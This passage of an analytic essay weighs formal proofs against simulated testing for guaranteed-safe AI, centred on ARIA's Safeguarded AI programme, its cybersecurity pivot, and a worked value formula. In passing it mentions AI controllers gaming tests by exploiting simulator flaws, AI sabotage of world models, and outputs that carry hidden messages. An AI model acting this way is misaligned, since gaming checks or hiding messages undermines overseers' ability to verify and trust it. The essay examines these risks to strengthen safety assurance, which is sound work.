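Testing vehicles in simulation requires realistic camera images as well as physics, which favours a learned image generator inside a conventional simulator. Formal models are useful for narrow questions such as whether two aircraft will collide. Testing robots that handle soft or unfamiliar objects depends more on learned simulators, because accurate equations for those objects are hard to write.

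Property-based testing is the first choice for software because it runs the real program, takes little effort, and has found bugs in widely used code. A formal reference model like Cedar's is worth adding when a component is small and a mistake would be serious.

Open-ended agents are the hardest case for a formal world model, because the model would have to cover people, messages and websites. Language-model environments can at least simulate these, and code can check the agent's logs for concrete violations such as forbidden file access. People still have to read the transcripts where identifying a violation takes judgement.

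These rankings come from separate studies with different systems and different measures of success. The comparisons with property-based tests at Cedar and with video models in *PolaRiS* are the closest to direct ones, but Cedar's methods tested different parts of the code, and the simulated scenes in *PolaRiS* weren't written for proofs. No experiment seems to have compared a formal world model with a learned simulator or an auditing agent at finding the same faults in the same policy. Researchers could plant 50 faults in a robot controller, give each method the same budget, including the cost of building its model, and count the faults found and the false alarms. They would first need the formal tools that Dalrymple expects at the end of 2027.

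## Does the testing fallback justify the investment?

The largest funder of guaranteed-safe AI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA has already abandoned part of the original plan, and chose to pursue proofs about narrower systems rather than fall back on simulated testing.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", his name for the system that does the proof gating. He didn't think testing could replace it. Evaluations can reveal problems, he argued, but finding none gives very little confidence that the model has none, because users may prompt it in ways the testers never tried.

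Dalrymple's plan also depended on persuading AI developers and governments that guaranteed-safe AI could protect humanity from dangerous AI within 15 years, and in the meantime earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperating on the safe route would then be rational. He thought the prevailing view was about 30 years and 3%.

ARIA planned to fund a modelling language with proof-checking software, as well as applications in areas such as electricity grids. It also planned to give one organisation £18 million to adapt frontier AI models so that they can write world models, verify safety and train policies.

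The £18 million award was the closest the programme came to the testing fallback. Dalrymple originally wanted only sound bounds from it, but later agreed to accept some estimates that are sure to be right only after unlimited computation. One acceptable method combined such estimates with a search for the worst case the model allows, which is level 7 on the verifier ladder.

ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections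 of power grids and water systems.

The applications changed too. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

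ARIA let the existing projects finish but dropped a planned second round for physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

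According to Ammann's May 2026 thesis, another reason for the change is that governments now seem less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. Its infrastructure would still store counterexamples, but mainly to help AI agents improve their next attempt at a proof.

Cybersecurity is a promising area for proofs because the verifier often doesn't need a model of the physical world. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals limits the problem to attacks that arrive as data over a network or through a computer's internal connections, leaving out phishing and physical tampering. In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including a version for a manned helicopter.

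Testing is a poor substitute for proof in this area. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) argues that better bug-finding tools help attackers and defenders about equally. An attacker can use a bug at once, while a defender has to write a fix and install it everywhere, and each fix removes only one bug.

A formal test harness would add little here, because if nobody can prove that a firewall is secure, testers can attack the real firewall instead of a simulated one. The physical systems in the round that ARIA dropped would have needed world models that testers could reuse.

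ARIA's call set aside £2 million to £3 million for a red team, which spends one week in every eight testing the software that the other teams have built and verified by attacking it. ARIA funds this because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof may be false. The red team therefore looks for problems that a successful proof missed, whereas the testing fallback is for cases where nobody finds a proof.

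Dalrymple himself has given up on the original strategy. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2026, he recalled estimating in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, and said it "would need to have been ready now" to prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He still believes the approach is technically possible, but he no longer expects rival countries to slow down together. He hopes instead that well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones.

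### Why the cause of failure matters

Proofs and tests rely on the same world model and specification. Testing is a good substitute if both are good and only the proof is missing, but a flaw in either one also carries over to the test harness.

Suppose the engineers have an accurate model of the battery's grid and the right limits on frequency and temperature, but no verifier can prove anything useful about the neural network that acts as the controller. Ammann accepts that a conventional proof may not be feasible for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. The testers can still search the whole model for failures and use random runs to bound the failure rate. If the controller turns out to be unsafe, they may also discover why the proof failed.

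One way a model can be inaccurate is by allowing things that can't happen, such as demand that jumps back and forth ten times a second. The verifier may then find no proof even for a safe controller. The engineers then know that something is wrong, and a search can show them which impossible behaviour is preventing the proof.

If the model leaves something out, such as heat in the battery's cells, the proof may still succeed. The project will then appear to have worked, so nobody will think of falling back on tests. Engineers would need a different simulator or the real battery to find the problem. They could keep the search algorithms and the software that records runs, but those are the cheapest parts of the harness.

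An inadequate specification can also let an unsafe system pass. In this case a test harness is slightly more useful than a proof, because engineers can inspect its runs and may notice that a rule is missing.

Even if the proofs work, companies may not buy them. Dalrymple took this risk seriously in the 2024 thesis, where he wanted to challenge the view that businesses would simply adopt mainstream AI. If a company rejects the gatekeeper because it blocks too many harmless actions, it may still accept a test harness, which reports failures and lets engineers decide what to do. But a company that won't pay anyone to model its factory will have no model to run tests in either.

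Proof gating would leave much of the economy uncovered if the verifier also required a proof that each answer was the only correct one. Dalrymple estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that tasks with such answers generate about 5% to 12% of GDP. Testing could cover more tasks because it doesn't require a unique answer, but it wouldn't stop a system from using its choice of answer to send a hidden message.

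If time runs out, an unfinished model is more useful for testing than for verification. Engineers can check by hand whether a failure found in a rough model could really happen, while a proof about a rough model establishes little about the real grid. However, the formal modelling tools are due only at the end of 2027, so a team that needs tests before then will have to use an ordinary simulator.

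### Proofs are getting cheaper

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, so Dalrymple's plan is less likely to fail because the proofs are impossible to find than it was when he drew it up.

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. ARIA's call for proposals gives the example of seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system), whose proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which language models had to write code and prove that it met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. Newer models can probably do much better.

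But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so a perfect score would show that a model could satisfy any specification it was given, not that the specification described what people wanted. In her letter, Ammann says that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, made a similar argument earlier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a passage in which he accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but says that many of the greatest difficulties come before that, in modelling and specification.

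AI can help with these steps too. Ammann's reply to Dickson describes assistants that would suggest parts of a model, edit existing ones and extract hypotheses from scientific papers. She doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because its mistakes or deliberate sabotage could end up in the model. People would have to check the result, which could be an enormous job for a large model. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to help them audit a formal account of what science knows about the Earth.

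The case for the fallback therefore weakens as proofs become easier to produce. A test harness is most useful when only the proof search fails, and AI is making that less common. A larger share of the remaining failures will come from a bad model or specification, where a harness is much less useful.

Large AI models are an important exception. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that formal tools can't handle these models' weights, so anyone who wants assurance about one has to test it. But a large model usually works as a general agent, the hardest kind of policy to test in a formal world model.

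### Putting a value on the fallback

A simple formula combines these considerations. Suppose the attempt at proof has failed. For each possible cause, let *p* be the probability that it was responsible, *h* the value of a formal harness in that case, and *a* the value of the best cheaper alternative, such as an ordinary simulator. On this scale, 0 means no useful assurance and 1 means a working proof system. The value of the fallback is

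*V* = Σ *p* · max(0, *h* − *a*)

where the sum runs over all the causes. The formula subtracts *a* because the team could have had the alternative without paying for a formal model. A cause never contributes less than zero, since a team that knows the harness is worse will use the alternative.

The table applies the formula to three of the causes. All the numbers are invented.

| Why the proofs failed | Probability | Value of the harness | Value of the alternative | Contribution |
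|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could find them | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 |
| The world model was inaccurate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The specification was inadequate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |

The total is 0.125, so the fallback is worth an eighth as much as a working proof system. If we didn't subtract the value of the alternative, the harness's average value would be 0.35, nearly three times too high.

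Almost 90% of the total comes from cases where nobody could find the proofs. If progress in AI halved the probability of that cause to 0.1, and the other two causes rose to 0.55 and 0.35, the total would drop to about 0.07. Someone who put that probability at 0.6, with 0.25 and 0.15 for the others, would get about 0.34. People who disagree about the fallback may therefore just expect proofs to fail for different reasons.

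The value of the alternative matters just as much and varies between domains. For a firewall, ordinary fuzzing of the real code might be worth 0.75, and the first row would then contribute only 0.01. A formal model can still help test software. Comparing the code of Amazon's Cedar with its formal model exposed ten bugs, but that model was small and the developers also used it for successful proofs.

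A similar problem arises with electricity grids, because engineers already have good simulators of them. A team can add a temporal-logic monitor to an existing simulator without building a model fit for proofs. If the simulator and monitor together are worth 0.7, the first row contributes 0.02.

A formal harness has the largest advantage where scientists understand a system well enough to model it but nobody has built a good simulator. HASH's work on pharmaceutical supply chains may be an example, because its models had to combine knowledge from dozens of people in the industry. ARIA's accounts of the work give no results from testing a policy in those models, so it is too early to say how useful they would be.

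### Guarantees or estimates?

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach deserves serious investment even though it may not fully succeed. She wants an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of research projects that provides the most effective safety methods available at each stage, however quickly AI advances. She says guaranteed-safe AI belongs in it, partly because incomplete success could still protect critical infrastructure. Developers could also reuse a world model and specification across AI systems, which would spread the cost.

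Only part of this case applies to testing. Ammann's examples of incomplete success include verified hardware and bug-free software, which involve smaller proofs rather than tests. The argument about reuse does apply, because the same battery model could be used to test this year's controller and next year's.

Dickson objects that models of the real world yield estimates, not guarantees. He says researchers' claims would be "much more reasonable" if they wanted only rough estimates of failure rates from formal models, but he thinks most of them promise proofs that complex AI systems will never fail in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had proved nothing about the physical landing or what would happen if a transistor failed.

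Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't have to mean certainty. A verifier can prove that a failure has at most a 1% probability, relative to a model that allows for several kinds of uncertainty. She also points out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

Her reply corrects the claim that guaranteed-safe AI must promise zero risk, but any guarantee still depends on the model. If the battery's model omits heat, a proved limit of 1% on risk is no more reliable than a proved limit of zero.

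Dickson's argument is a weaker objection to the testing fallback than to the proof programme, because testers want only an estimate. But it also gives funders less reason to pay extra for a formal model. To justify the extra money, a formal model's estimates have to be more useful than an ordinary simulator's, unless the funder is paying mainly for the chance of a later proof.

Hatfield-Dodds made a different complaint in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but talk about the need for guarantees on advanced AI when they argue that it is important. The fallback has the same weakness, because it works best on something like a battery controller and worst on a general agent.

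He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test the ideas. ARIA has since dropped the second round for physical systems, so a demonstration with a large world model may not appear before the programme ends in late 2027. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027.

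Testing would also lose a benefit that Ammann expects from proofs. She argues that proofs can help rivals reach agreements, because each side can check a certificate without trusting the other. Clean test results are less convincing, since the tester may have chosen easy cases.

Under the plan in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the programme would explore certificates showing that the random numbers used in a calculation came from a public source that outsiders could check. A tester could use the same source to choose 10,000 situations for the battery controller. Outsiders could then confirm that the tester hadn't handpicked the situations, and rerun the tests. To rerun them, they would need access to the controller, which its owner might want to keep secret.

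### Adding a harness to a proof project

Whether the fallback justifies its cost depends on how much of it a proof project would already have paid for. ARIA's platform is the clearest example of a shared component. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £14.2 million for teams to build the software and interfaces. According to the 2024 thesis, people would use the interfaces to review sample runs and conduct red-teaming as well as inspect proofs. A test harness could use the same system to store specifications, model versions and counterexamples.

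Testers would have less use for the mathematical theory. ARIA lists 22 funded theory projects, which should together produce one definition of the programme's formal languages. The ultimate aim is to build models that over-approximate a wide range of real systems, but testers of the battery would still have to make such a model runnable.

Suppose a working proof system would be worth £50 million to a grid operator, and that developing it would cost £10 million. Making the model runnable would cost another £1 million. The proofs have a 30% chance of working, and the other values are the same as in the table.

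A successful proof is worth 0.75 × £50 million more than the alternative. With a 0.3 chance of success, its expected value is 0.3 × 0.75 × £50 million, or about £11.3 million, slightly more than the project's £10 million cost. The fallback adds 0.7 × 0.125 × £50 million, or about £4.4 million, for an extra £1 million. Adding a harness is clearly worthwhile here, but the fallback would not pay for the project on its own.

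If the chance of success is only 10%, the proofs are worth about £3.8 million and the fallback about £5.6 million, which together is less than the £11 million cost. Most of that value comes from testing, so a funder this pessimistic about proofs should look for a cheaper way to build a harness, which wouldn't need proof certificates or an over-approximate model.

These figures assume that funders spend all the money before learning whether the project will work. They can usually spend it in stages, though, and stop early, as ARIA did when it cancelled the £18 million award before choosing a winner. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles and choose a new target after each one, so they can respond quickly when AI systems get better at writing proofs.

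A team could do the same for the battery by first writing a specification and a rough model, then running tests in the model. They would compare the simulated runs with records from the real grid and replay some of the failures on a test rig. If the model predicted badly, they could correct it or stop before spending much on proofs. If it predicted well, they could keep testing and attempt a proof whenever a better AI system became available.

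Testing early would address the most likely cause of failure in the table, an inaccurate model, so it might be more valuable at the start of a proof project than as a fallback at the end.

A formal harness becomes a better investment relative to other testing methods only if its cost falls faster than theirs or its results improve more. Ammann's 2026 thesis aims to make modelling and verification cheaper and easier to reuse, and cheaper models would lower the cost of the harness. But AI also lowers the cost of the alternatives, since a language model that can help write a formal world model can also write an ordinary simulator or a set of property-based tests.

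Falling costs can also be a reason to wait. If a model costs £1 million today and will cost £250,000 in a year, delaying saves £750,000. Waiting makes sense if the controller won't be in use until then, but not if it is already running. Similarly, ARIA decided in 2025 not to pay for specialised AI abilities that it expected general models to acquire soon.

### The cost of misplaced trust

The formula assumes that a team will switch to the alternative when the harness is worse. But the team may not know that its world model is inaccurate, especially if all the tests pass.

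If the engineers keep using the harness in the table's second row, they get a value of 0.2 when they could have had 0.25. That row then contributes −0.025 instead of zero, which lowers the total from 0.125 to 0.1. The loss is small because they have only chosen a slightly worse test.

The loss is much larger if the operator removes another safeguard because of a clean result. Suppose the operator switches off the backup controller because the main one has passed every test, but the model omitted overheating. If that makes the harness worth −0.3 in the second row, the row contributes 0.5 × (−0.3 − 0.25), or −0.275. The total is now −0.15, so the operator would have been better off without the harness.

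In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds strongly supports monitoring systems while they operate, but notes that monitoring would be pointless if people truly believed they had a guarantee. A clean result from a formal harness could encourage people to believe they have one, particularly if managers hear that the controller passed "formal" tests and don't ask what the model left out.

Using the harness to train the controller would create another risk, because the controller might learn to game the tests. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that proof checkers are much harder for AI systems to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A controller trained to get high robustness values might exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as a battery that never heats up. Its test results would then improve while the real battery became more dangerous. Engineers who train on the harness's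 scores therefore need a separate simulator or a physical test rig to judge the final controller, and the cost of the fallback should include it.
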